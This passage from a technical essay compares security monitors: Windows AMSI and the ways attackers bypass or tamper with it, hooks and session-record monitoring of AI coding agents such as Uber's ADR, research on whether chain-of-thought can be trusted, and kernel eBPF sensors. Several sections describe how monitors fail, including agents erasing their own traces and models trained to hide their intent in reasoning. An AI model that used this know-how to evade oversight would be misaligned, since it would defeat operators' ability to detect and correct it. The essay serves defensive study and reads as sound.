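A host can also group related submissions under one session number, so a provider can judge several fragments together even if each one looks harmless alone.

In September 2018 Microsoft extended AMSI to macros, the small programs inside Office files. While a macro runs, Office keeps a rolling record of its calls to Windows and their arguments. When the macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office halts it and submits the record to the provider. If the provider judges the behavior malicious, Office closes the session; otherwise the macro continues. The provider can therefore see what the macro has done so far, regardless of what its text looks like.

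Astle and Graeber list the main hosts, which differ a good deal in what they submit:

| Host | What it submits |
|---|---|
| PowerShell | The text of each script block |
| VBScript and JScript, two older scripting languages | A sequence of the script's operations |
| Office macros | Recent calls and their arguments |
| .NET 4.8 and later, Microsoft's platform for running programs | The complete code of a component loaded from memory |
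| WMI, a Windows management service | A sequence of management operations |
| The Windows backup snapshot service | Requests to delete or resize a snapshot |
| Exchange Server | E-mail headers, with personal details removed where possible |

### What the provider receives

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019), in *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings*, compared AMSI events with command-line events recorded over one week inside a large antivirus company to find out how much AMSI adds. PowerShell produced 177 million command-line events and 374 million AMSI events, because one command can trigger several pieces of code. More than 8% of the AMSI events were over 16,000 characters long, compared with less than 0.0008% of the command lines. The keyword that defines a function appeared in 39% of AMSI events and 0.14% of command lines. A denylist of the kind Chen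 and Lin studied could check only the command lines.

Hendler and colleagues then trained a neural network on AMSI records and tested it on code from later months. It caught 89% of the malicious samples and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones. The company put it into service in April 2019, and in the first three months it processed over three billion events, with more than 80% of its alerts correct. The malicious samples came from known malware that the researchers ran in a sandbox, so the 89% is weak evidence of how well the network would catch newly written malware.

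AMSI's fidelity is high but not perfect. PowerShell submits a script block before running it and doesn't submit the values the block computes as it runs, so some obfuscation remains in the text AMSI scans. Hendler and colleagues mentioned "a few cases" of this in 2019. Five years later, Li and colleagues treated it as a larger problem, blaming it for low detection rates and reporting that malware exploits it heavily.

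PowerPeeler is a modified PowerShell engine that records the result of each relevant instruction and puts it in place of the disguised expression. Its results were correct 95% of the time, against 46% for the best earlier tool. In a small test on versions of one well-known malicious sample, the recovered text improved detection by Microsoft Defender, the antivirus product built into Windows. However, PowerPeeler has to run a script to recover its text, so it suits a laboratory better than a gate, which would have to decide before some of the script's content becomes readable.

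AMSI also captures the meaning of a script better than the alternatives available to antivirus makers. text/plain's *Defensive Technology*, a post on the blog of a Microsoft Defender employee, points out that kernel drivers record file and process activity without much context, while scanners of downloaded files receive the content still obfuscated. AMSI collects the content between those two points.

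Even plain code doesn't show who is using it or why. Hendler and colleagues had this problem when they labeled their data, because malicious programs often load ordinary PowerShell modules, and AMSI submits the modules' code along with the rest. To avoid labeling those modules as malware, they counted code as malicious only if it had never appeared on a clean machine.

The provider also has to recognize what kind of content it has received, because a search for signs of a malicious compiled program won't find much in a line of shell commands. text/plain's *Participatory Extensible Security* (2026) criticizes AMSI's request format as too generic. When SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, began submitting incoming web requests, existing security products received a type of data that their makers hadn't planned for.

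### Programs that never ask

AMSI works only if a host calls it, which text/plain describes as its biggest limitation. When AMSI launched, The Register (2015) reported that Microsoft's Lee Holmes was urging developers to add the call to their applications. Microsoft added the call to many of its products, but its Defender documentation says AMSI doesn't support Python or Perl. This is a serious gap for anyone monitoring coding agents, which often write and run Python.

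Hosts may also skip the scan to save time. The older Windows script engines may call AMSI only when a script creates an object that could be dangerous. Web browsers never submit the JavaScript on web pages, because it runs in a strict sandbox and scanning would slow it down. This is reasonable as long as scripts can't escape the sandbox.

Office's exceptions are harder to defend. According to RCPmag's *Malware Blocking Office 365 ProPlus* (2018), Office didn't scan macros in trusted documents, in documents from trusted locations, or on machines where the user had enabled all macros. An administrator could choose to scan every document. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the scan by getting a file into a trusted folder. By Anderson's reasoning, the trusted folder is therefore part of the security apparatus.

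### A check inside the process it checks

Microsoft's *Developer audience, and sample code* requires a provider to run "in-process", in the host's own memory. This saves the time needed to start another process or copy data to one. *text/plain* describes the disadvantages for ordinary users. A computer may have several providers, and a faulty one can crash every program that calls it, usually without a useful error message. A slow one can slow down those programs for years without the user finding out why.

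The arrangement also makes AMSI easy to tamper with. PowerShell runs a script in the same process that holds the code for requesting scans, so the processor's two modes don't protect that code from the script. The check is intact when the first script in a PowerShell process is scanned, but if the provider fails to recognize that script as malicious, the script may be able to alter the check for every later script in the process.

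AMSI handles requests for administrator rights more safely. When a program makes such a request, a separate Windows component submits the details, and the provider must run in its own protected process. So the program being examined doesn't contain the code that requests the scan or the code that performs it.

### Three kinds of evasion

Attackers may alter malicious content until the provider no longer recognizes it, disable the check from within the process running their script, or move the work to a program that never calls AMSI.

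Disabling the check has long been popular. One method became public in May 2016, less than a year after Windows 10 came out. In *AMSI bypasses remain tricks of the malware trade*, Gallagher counted attempts to disable the check in data that the security company Sophos collected from February to May 2021. The 2016 method still made up about 1% of them, while more than 98% tampered with the scanning code in the running process's memory.

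These are shares of attempts, not of attackers. During the same months, one cryptocurrency-mining worm tried to infect a Sophos customer's computers more than 300 times a day per machine at its peak. A few persistent programs like that could account for much of the 98%. The figures also exclude any attempts Sophos failed to detect.

Moves to other hosts are harder to count, but several are documented. According to Microsoft, after AMSI began covering Office macros in 2018, the groups behind the malware families Trickbot, Zloader and Ursnif turned to an older Excel macro language that AMSI didn't yet cover. Microsoft later extended AMSI to that language. Gallagher describes attackers who switched to an old version of PowerShell, brought their own script engine or, in extreme cases, installed a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and worked inside it.

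A similar shift may be under way in ClickFix attacks, in which a web page persuades people to paste a malicious command into their own computer. Victims used to paste it into the Windows Run dialog. In June 2026 text/plain reported that test versions of Windows had begun sending AMSI the text that users paste into that dialog from the internet. But in February 2026 a widespread campaign had already begun directing victims to Windows Terminal instead, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns ClickFix attacks targeting Windows Terminal to trick users*. If the pasted command runs in PowerShell, PowerShell's own scan still applies.

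### What the defenders restored

Security companies responded to tampering by treating the attempt itself as malicious. A script that disables AMSI normally has to pass through AMSI first, while the check still works. As Hendler and colleagues note, several antivirus makers have built detectors specifically for such scripts, and most products now block the 2016 method in its original form. Attackers therefore disguise the disabling code, and the provider again has to recognize disguised text. The detectors make AMSI harder to tamper with, but only by methods that the provider can recognize.

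PowerShell's script logging gives defenders a record even when the provider misses something. According to Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015), the engine can log every script block it processes, including code that a script generates as it runs, so the log contains both the disguised version and the decoded one. Because many companies think of turning on this logging only after an attack, PowerShell automatically logs blocks containing features common in malicious scripts, as a "record of last resort".

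Logging restores evidence but doesn't stop anything. The log is also a new target, because scripts may contain passwords and an intruder can read a log stored on the same machine, so Microsoft added a way to encrypt sensitive entries. An intruder can also flood a log of limited size until the earlier entries disappear, so Microsoft advises administrators to copy entries to another computer as soon as possible. Copying also helps protect against tampering. The script runs in the same process as the engine that writes the log, but altering that process can't change the copies on the other computer.

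Restricted language modes remove some of the ways to tamper with AMSI. The same policy that limits which programs may run on a computer can also confine PowerShell to a mode without direct access to Windows functions and .NET. Published methods of disabling AMSI have used that access. Legitimate scripts that rely on it also stop working in this mode.

The limit on programs also improves coverage. In a 2016 discussion about adding AMSI scanning to Python, someone asked what would stop an attacker from supplying a different interpreter that didn't call AMSI. Dower (2016), a Python developer, answered that administrators could restrict which programs could run. AMSI can't close this gap itself, because it scans only what interpreters send it.

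Retiring old engines closes another gap in coverage, but slowly. PowerShell 2.0, which predates AMSI, remained available for ten years after AMSI's launch because some organizations still needed it. Microsoft deprecated it in 2017 and, according to the company's *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (2025), removed it from new releases of Windows 11 starting in August 2025 and of Windows Server 2025 starting that September. A script that requests the old engine on those releases now runs in version 5.1, which calls AMSI.

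Removing PowerShell would be more drastic, and government agencies advise against it. NZ NCSC's *Keeping PowerShell* (2022), joint guidance from agencies in New Zealand, the United States and Britain, recommends configuring and monitoring PowerShell so that administrators can keep using it and defenders can detect abuse. Removing it would also eliminate one of the few script engines that submit their code for inspection.

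### Moving the provider out

text/plain hopes that a future version of AMSI will stop loading security companies' code into every host, perhaps as part of a new Windows platform for security products. A provider in a separate process could crash without taking the host down with it, and a script couldn't reach it by altering the host's memory. But the request for a scan would still come from the host, and a script with enough control over the host could prevent the request or change what it contained.

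The main weakness of a sensor inside a script engine is that the code it inspects can interfere with it. The engine holds the code in its clearest form, but it also runs that code in the same process as the sensor. The monitoring hooks that some security products insert into other programs have the same weakness. It doesn't apply equally to every AMSI host. Exchange Server, for example, submits an e-mail header for scanning without running it, so the header can't interfere with the scan in this way.

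### The value of a sensor that attackers can evade

AMSI has been useful despite this. Matt Graeber, who published the 2016 method of disabling it, later wrote with Astle that it was "one of the most significant improvements in endpoint security optics". A sensor that attackers can evade may still be worth having if evading it takes effort or leaves traces.

There is fair evidence that AMSI makes attackers' work harder. The malware groups that abandoned ordinary Office macros after 2018 had to use a more rudimentary language, and Microsoft eventually extended AMSI to cover that language too. Most tampering also requires an attacker to have partly compromised the computer already, as text/plain notes, and one of AMSI's main purposes is to stop attacks that would give them that initial access.

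Inventing a way to bypass AMSI may take skill, but once somebody publishes a working method, others can copy or buy it without that skill. F-Secure's *Hunting for AMSI bypasses* describes demonstration code that a security company released in May 2018 and that criminals then adopted. Gallagher found that a commercial product for simulating attacks offered memory tampering as an option.

Legitimate scripts rarely have a reason to disable a security check, so an alert about tampering is more informative than most. But the provider has to detect the attempt while it is happening. If it misses a successful attempt, submissions from that process stop, and the provider can't distinguish an engine whose check has been disabled from one that is idle. Only a separate record could show that the engine is still running scripts.

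For a company that protects millions of computers, AMSI's advantages clearly outweigh its weaknesses, because many attackers reuse known methods and stopping some attacks helps even if others get through. For an operator worried about one capable adversary, AMSI's alerts are still worth acting on, but once that adversary has run code inside the engine, a lack of alerts doesn't show that the system is safe.

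## Inspection inside the agent program: prompts, reasoning and tool calls

The agent program's record of the conversation may show why a script was run, which is information AMSI can't supply. A monitor connected to the agent program can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. Whether the monitor can also stop the agent depends on the type of connection.

### Callbacks, middleware, traces and session records

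A callback is outside code that the agent program runs at a fixed moment. The hooks in Claude Code are callbacks, and users can write them in several forms, from a short script to a second agent that investigates before deciding. A hook can reject a user's prompt or block a tool call. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a callback can also rewrite a tool call before it runs. The kit's callbacks block the tool call if they time out, whereas Claude Code's ordinary hooks mostly let the action proceed when they fail.

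The agent has to wait for any callback that can block it. An operator can avoid the wait by running a hook in the background, but Claude Code then continues without the hook's result, so the hook can only report.

Middleware is code between the agent program and the model or the tools, where it can hold or rewrite the messages that pass through it. One example is a probe in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic, it scans each tool result before the result enters the model's context and attaches a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The probe doesn't remove the text, so this protection depends on the model's response to the warning.

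Middleware can also change the behavior it is meant to record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* that connecting an agent program to a substitute model interface may change its settings or how it makes calls, so the recorded run may differ from a normal one. They prefer traces that the agent program exports as it works. They built their system to compare agent programs, but a security team could use the same kind of trace.

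A trace consists of spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, end, outcome and parent operation. In Wang and colleagues' system, an adapter inside the agent framework detects the operation and translates it into a common vocabulary. The parent links then show which model call led to which tool call, which a reader would have to guess from a flat log. The spans follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Traces only report what the agent does, and by default they may include little detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes the conversation history and the model's standing instructions optional, and in April 2026 the conventions were still marked as in development. An operator who turns on tracing without choosing to include the messages gets timings and names but not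 the content that is the main reason to monitor at this layer.

The last method requires no changes to the agent program. Many agent programs save their sessions so that users can resume them, and a separate sensor can read the saved files. Claude Code keeps these files on the user's computer for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. The sensor can detect an action only after the program has written it to the file.

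| Method | When the monitor gets the event | Can it block the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Callback before a tool call | Before the tool runs | Yes, unless it runs in the background or fails open |
| Callback after a tool call | After the tool runs | No, but it can warn the model |
| Middleware | While the message is on its way | Yes, if its makers built it to |
| Exported trace | During or after the operation | No |
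| Session records | When the sensor next reads the files | No |

### Uber's ADR system

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's Agentic AI Detection and Response system, which monitors agents using session records. The ride-hailing company has run the system for more than ten months. It covers over 7,200 of the company's computers and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

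Its sensor is a small program on each computer. Once an hour, it reads the local databases and log files of three coding agents, Cursor, Cline and Claude Code. It matches up the entries to rebuild each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. It also records the installed software packages and the outside tool servers the agent can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Each run takes 0.18 seconds on average, and the sensor then forwards the sessions to a central system for analysis.

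Li, Hu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a user who asks an agent to summarize a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking product. The agent reads the user's private keys and then contacts a web address. Conventional endpoint security software would record a file read and a network connection, both ordinary events on a developer's computer. They are clearly out of place when compared with the user's request for a summary.

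The team considered a gateway, middleware at the network edge that intercepts traffic to models and tools. They judged it easier to build but rejected it as the main sensor because it would require changing the agent programs, wouldn't work with streamed replies, and would miss local details such as installed packages.

The detector works in two stages because a thorough analysis of every event would cost too much. In the triage stage, a language model screens every event and passes on any that isn't clearly harmless. In the reasoning stage, a stronger model investigates these events. It can look up the source code of the tool the agent called, descriptions of known attacks, and the company's security policies. Before deployment, a separate set of agents invents variations on known attacks and tries them in a sandbox. The successful ones are added to the attack descriptions that the reasoning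 stage consults.

To test the detector, the team built a benchmark of 302 tasks, drawn partly from Uber's experience. Attacks or policy violations appeared in 42 tasks, and the other 260 were harmless. ADR caught 28 of the 42 (67%) and raised no false alarms. The team also ran it on AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection with 93 tasks, where it found all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on the 55 harmless tasks.

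The sample had only 42 attacks, so the true detection rate on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 79%. ADR detected all nine attacks that aimed to bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only one of the five in which the agent abused permissions it already had. Five cases are too few to draw a conclusion, but a weakness here would be worrying because an agent on a developer's computer starts with so many permissions.

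The benchmark probably favors ADR somewhat. The same team designed both, and the attack descriptions available to the reasoning stage follow the same list of 17 techniques used to create the test attacks. But the detector used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current models, so a version with newer models might do better.

### False alarms at 10,000 sessions a day

The team adapted three other detectors for the test and compared ADR with them. LlamaFirewall is a guardrail from Meta, GuardAgent checks an agent's actions against written policies, and ALRPHFS checks them against learned attack patterns. LlamaFirewall raised 40 false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks, or 15.4%. At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions a day would produce about 1,540 false alarms.

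ADR raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but at 95% confidence that result is still compatible with any false-alarm rate up to about 1.15%, or about 115 false alarms a day. If the true rate is *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − *p*)²⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.15%.

| Detector | Attacks found (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Implied false alarms per 10,000 harmless sessions |
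|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 0, but up to about 115 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | About 1,310 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | About 1,150 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | About 1,540 |

These projections assume that real sessions resemble the benchmark's harmless tasks, which may not be true. ADR's results show how much the choice of tasks matters. It raised three false alarms on AgentDojo's 55 harmless tasks, a rate of 5.5%, which would mean about 545 false alarms a day.

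The problem is worse in practice because attacks, which make up 14% of the benchmark, are presumably a tiny share of a company's sessions. If ten of Uber's 10,000 daily sessions were attacks, ADR would find about seven of them at the benchmark's detection rate. At the upper limit of its false-alarm rate, analysts would have to pick those seven out of about 120 alerts.

Analysts at Uber classified 49% of ADR's live alerts as false positives. Another 34% were real problems, and 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. Li, Hu and colleagues explain that many of the false positives were complicated but innocent sessions, such as the analysis of a large body of code, which the detector had escalated as a precaution. These percentages are shares of alerts, so they don't give a false-alarm rate per session. Analysts could manage this proportion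 of false positives if there were few alerts, but a large number would exhaust them.

A company can catch more attacks if it accepts more alarms. Removing the triage stage and sending everything to the reasoning stage raised detection from 67% to about 80%, with two false alarms. At Uber's volume, two in 260 would be about 77 false alarms a day. The change also raised the cost per task from 2.4 to 3.1 cents. Triage lets some attacks through, and it saves less money than one might expect because it cleared only 41% of the benchmark's tasks.

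OpenAI has a larger deployment with far fewer serious alerts. IT Brief Australia reports that the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these were caused by staff testing the system on purpose, and no real session reached the highest level. But OpenAI was looking for signs of misaligned behavior, and most of the real problems at Uber were exposed passwords and keys, which are much more common. OpenAI's monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but doesn't establish how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

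Both systems detect problems after they happen. At Uber, ADR found hundreds of credentials that had been accidentally shared outside the company's network, but its alerts often arrived after the damage was done. The team therefore added hooks to Cursor and Claude Code that search each prompt for credentials and block any prompt containing them before it leaves the computer. The hooks use text patterns and a measure of how random a string looks, without a language model. They flagged 212 distinct strings, of which 206 were real credentials. Simple rules work well here because passwords and keys have recognizable forms. Li, Hu and colleagues found that such rules fail when an attack can only be recognized from what a tool does or why the agent called it.

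### What the agent program doesn't record

The agent program's record is complete only for what passes through the program. Like Prempti's log, it shows the command that started a test run but not what the tests did, although it also includes whatever they printed. Traces don't automatically fill this gap. Anthropic notes that Claude Code removes its trace-export settings from every process it starts, so a program that can produce its own traces won't inherit the agent's settings for sending them.

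Coverage can also fail inside the agent program. A Claude Code hook that records the results of the main shell tool doesn't run for the other tool that can start shell commands. Hooks in a user's personal settings don't apply to cloud sessions. ADR's sensor reads the records of only three agents, so if an employee installs a fourth, Uber needs another way to find out about it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues need a separate adapter for each framework's traces.

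The agent program records its own messages with high fidelity. It has the exact tool call it sent and the exact result it received, so it doesn't have to guess how another program will interpret them. But the call contains only a name and some arguments, and a malicious tool can do something quite different from what its name suggests. When Li, Hu and colleagues prevented the reasoning stage from looking up the tools' source code, detection fell from 67% to 57%, the largest drop for any component they removed. Removing the company's policies made almost no difference.

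### Records kept by the watched program

ADR relies on files that the watched program writes. Anthropic warns that the files Claude Code writes are unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. An agent normally has its user's permissions, so it may be able to change or delete the record of its own actions unless something confines it. The best defense is to send copies to another system, as ADR does, but with an hourly schedule the only copy of a new record can stay on the computer for up to an hour.

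Callbacks are harder to tamper with if an administrator controls them. Claude Code lets an organization install hooks that user and project settings can't turn off, and block all other hooks except those in plugins the organization requires. An agent program also has an advantage over AMSI because it runs commands in separate processes, while AMSI's check shares a process with the script it inspects. But a hook runs only if the agent program calls it, so anyone who can replace or alter that program can prevent the call.

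This weakness is acceptable for honest mistakes and most prompt injections, although an injection could direct the agent to erase its traces. If an agent works against its operator, investigators need a second record, kept somewhere the agent can't write.

Storing these records also creates a risk. If a command prints a password, Claude Code saves the password in the session file. A central archive then collects such secrets from thousands of employees, along with everything they typed. Uber removes secrets from the stored records where it can, restricts access to security staff and deletes the records after 13 months. Kernel events can also be sensitive, but they don't contain employees' questions to an assistant.

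### Whether stated reasons can be relied on

There is good evidence that a monitor benefits from seeing the user's request, which only the agent program holds. While developing auto mode, Anthropic tried a judge that received only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the user's messages to the judge's input corrected the overblocking.

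Even the request can mislead a monitor when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so anything the first agent made up looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with what the person asked for.

The agent's stated reasons are less reliable evidence, and monitors often can't get them in full. According to Anthropic's documentation, the readable reasoning returned with a reply is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and many models omit it by default. Codex's readable reasoning is also a summary. ADR therefore collects only the version of an agent's reasoning that the model's provider releases.

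Companies with access to the full text of a model's reasoning have found it valuable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors in 24 environments, some of which gave models an opportunity to cheat or deceive. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that had only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. There were exceptions. For example, monitoring worked poorly in a test of whether models change their answers to please the user.

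This seems to conflict with Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's own words from auto mode's judge. The difference may be partly due to the kinds of text involved. Anthropic was worried about persuasive explanations, such as a claim that the user had already approved an action, while OpenAI's monitors looked for signs of intent in reasoning the model produced for its own use. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about their behavior and found the reasoning behind the replies more revealing than the replies themselves. A monitor should therefore give more weight to an agent's reasoning, when available, than to what the agent tells the user.

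A useful account of an agent's reasoning may still be inaccurate. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. An operator therefore can't test a model once and assume its explanations will be equally reliable for every job.

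*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the faithfulness of a model's reasoning and its usefulness to a monitor have to be tested separately. In the first experiment, three openly available models looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found some evidence that one model's reasoning reflected its internal computation. When they suppressed an internal signal linked to identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals.

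A panel of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The panel had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades for that model matched the human grades 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. Across all three models whose analyses were graded, the panel recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it unanimously accepted a confident explanation of a memory error that could not have happened.

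In the second experiment, models answered factual questions that came with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of the hint, but a simple rule based only on the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success provided no evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Seven analyses of one model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

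These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because judging whether a technical argument is right is harder than spotting a stated plan to cheat. The models were also much smaller than those in leading coding agents. But the panel's failure is relevant to agents, which will often give a technical reason for doing something unusual. A monitor may accept that reason because it sounds plausible. Li, Ma and colleagues also warn that summaries can make this worse by removing signs of doubt and making the reasoning appear more coherent than it was.

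Training can make an agent's stated reasons even less reliable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalizing models for "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehavior, and the models learned to hide their intent. A company that buys access to a model usually can't check whether the model's training had this effect. If the reasoning contains a plan to steal a password, the operator has good reason to stop the agent. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence that an action is safe, and it isn't enough to justify an action that the user's request doesn't explain.

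## Watching system calls from the kernel

An agent may give a false reason for reading a password file, or none, but a process still has to make a system call to open the file. A sensor in the kernel can record that call without relying on the model's reasoning or the agent program's logs, so it is most useful when those are unreliable.

### How a kernel sensor gets its events

The recent Linux sensors for agents use eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel. An administrator attaches each program to a point in the kernel's code, and the kernel runs it whenever execution reaches that point. According to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), before a program can run, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyzes it and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the program will finish and will use only valid memory. This should make a crash like the one behind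 the CrowdStrike outage less likely than with an ordinary driver.

The verifier also limits how complex these programs can be. Each has a stack, or working memory, of only 512 bytes (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *AgentLoupe*). Developers therefore split the work between an eBPF part, which records events in a buffer and keeps small tables, and an ordinary program outside the kernel, which reads the buffer and does the analysis. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Argus whose kernel part is about 1,080 lines of code. Its outside program matches text and queries a language model. A thousand lines is small enough to inspect completely, as Anderson required, although the sensor also depends on the millions of lines of kernel code around it.

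Sensors can attach to Linux in several ways. A tracepoint is a marker that kernel developers put in the code for monitoring, and its format stays stable across versions. A probe can attach to almost any function in the kernel or in an ordinary program, including where there is no tracepoint. However, it may stop working when developers change the function. Agent-Warden puts probes where functions return, so it can ignore reads and writes that failed. Tracepoints and probes are mainly for observation. A sensor that uses one can have a process killed, but usually only after the process has acted.

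Security-module hooks can refuse an action. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) traces them back more than twenty years, when several groups had written competing access controls for Linux and couldn't agree on the right model. The kernel developers built a common framework, Linux Security Modules, with hooks just before each access to an internal object such as a file or a process. At each hook, the kernel passes the details to whichever module is loaded and enforces its decision. Privileged users can now attach eBPF programs to these hooks, according to *LSM BPF Programs* in the Linux kernel documentation. Such a program can observe an operation and, as *ContractWarden* (2026) notes, deny it before it proceeds.

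Windows has two main sources of kernel events: kernel callbacks and Event Tracing for Windows. A kernel callback is a function that a security company's driver registers with Windows. Windows calls it when a certain kind of event occurs, such as the start of a process or a change to the registry, the database of system settings. The driver can block some of these events, including new processes, but is only notified of others. Event Tracing for Windows is a logging system to which parts of the kernel and many applications write events. A monitoring program can subscribe to the events it needs, but it can't block them and may lose some if it falls behind. Events that an application writes about itself come from user mode, so they are no better protected than AMSI's scan requests. Kashyap and colleagues limited Argus to Linux because the Windows version of eBPF doesn't yet offer the tracing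 functions it needs.

| Source of events | What triggers it | Can the monitor refuse the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint (Linux) | A marker that kernel developers placed in the code | No |
| Probe (Linux) | The start or end of almost any function | Not normally |
| Security-module hook (Linux) | An access to a file, process or other kernel object | Yes |
| Kernel callback (Windows) | An event of a registered kind, such as a new process | For some kinds of event |
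| Event tracing (Windows) | An event that Windows or an application logs | No |

### Tying a short-lived process to its agent

Agents generate these events quickly. *AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes a captured session in which a coding agent ran its loop five times in ten seconds. Each time, it started a shell that ran one command and exited. The developer saw a single response, while the kernel recorded 64 program starts and several network connections. The measurement covers only one session and comes from Sysdig, which sells monitoring based on such events. But the count is plausible, since one command can start many programs.

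Argus keeps a table of process numbers in the kernel, because a sensor that listed the running processes once a second would miss most of these programs. The table begins with the agent's main process and any descendants it already has. When a process in the table starts another, an eBPF program adds the new one, so monitoring begins with the child's first instruction. When a process ends, Argus removes its number. Argus's other eBPF programs look up the current process in this table and do nothing if it isn't there, which avoids most of the overhead for other processes. A second table, outside the kernel, records which process started which, so Argus can trace an event to the right session after the shell has exited.

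Linux reuses process IDs, so a sensor that fails to delete the entry for an old process may attribute another process's actions to the agent. Agent-Warden avoids this problem by attaching its data to the kernel's own record of the process, which the kernel removes when the process ends.

The monitor also has to recognize the agent at the top of the process tree. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Codex CLI and Claude Code run from distinctive program files, but Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, runs as a script inside the system's shared Node interpreter, so it looks like any other Node process from the kernel. Sysdig therefore had to write separate identification rules for each agent and its installation methods.

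### Following a mark through a file

Lineage fails when an agent's work continues in a process that the agent didn't start. For example, an agent can write a script that the system's scheduler runs an hour later. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and by then the agent may have exited.

Agent-Warden deals with this by marking processes and files that the agent may have influenced. The agent's main process starts with a mark, which spreads by four rules:

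1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it loads a different program.
2. When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file gets the mark.
3. When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

Cui and colleagues express the rules in matrix algebra, but the formula for a single event is simple. τ is 1 for anything marked and 0 for anything unmarked. An event that carries influence from *i* to *j* changes τ*ⱼ* to τ*ⱼ* ∨ τ*ᵢ*, where ∨ means "or". No event in the model changes a 1 back to a 0, so marks can only spread.

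In the paper's test, an agent starts a script, which inherits the mark and writes a temporary file. Another process renames the file. The file keeps the mark because Agent-Warden attaches it to the kernel's record of the file, not to the name. Later, an unrelated monitoring script starts a program to read the renamed file. That program gets the mark by the third rule and passes it to the monitoring script by the fourth. When the monitoring script writes to its own log, Agent-Warden can trace the log entry back to the agent.

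Cui and colleagues ran the same workload with Langfuse, which records traces inside agent applications. Its trace contained the agent's activity but not the later read or the log entry. They acknowledge that Langfuse could have followed the chain if the second program had been set up to pass on the trace's identifier. An operator can rarely arrange that for every program on a computer.

Agent-Warden reproduced the full chain in all 30 runs of each version on each of two machines. This shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use because Cui and colleagues chose the chain in advance. The overhead on a deliberately busy workload was 0.2 to 3.5%. The lower figures, from the faster machine, were smaller than the variation between runs.

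The fourth rule probably causes the most false links. Cui and colleagues added it to keep brief helper processes in the record, and they concede that a parent may never use anything its child read. In the test, one read marked the whole monitoring script, and everything the script writes afterward will carry the mark too. The prototype also loses a file's mark when the computer restarts or when the kernel clears the file's record from memory, and it doesn't follow data through network connections or memory that processes share.

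Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt its own label, so an investigator can trace an action to one exchange with the model instead of to a whole session. In one case study, it traced a scheduled job's network connection to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. In another, an agent had planted an instruction in a project file and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe added 4.5 to 8% to the running time of three tasks. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often its labels are wrong, which an investigator would need to know before relying on one.

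### When the monitor and the kernel read different things

A kernel sensor's record is useful only if it matches what the kernel did. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes several ways the two can differ, drawn from work on a sandbox called Janus. In Janus, when a program made a sensitive system call, a kernel module paused the call while a separate process outside the kernel checked it against a policy. If the process approved the call, the kernel carried it out.

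Much of the trouble came from the delay between the monitor's check and the kernel's action. A program passes simple numbers to the kernel directly, but for a file name it passes only the location of the text in its own memory. If another part of the program shares that memory, it can change the text after the monitor has approved it and before the kernel reads it. The monitor then has a record of a request that the kernel never carried out. Even if the text stays the same, it may refer to a different file by the time the kernel acts, because another process can rearrange folders or links in the meantime. Janus didn't support programs with several threads, which are parts that run at the same time and share memory, because these races were so hard to prevent.

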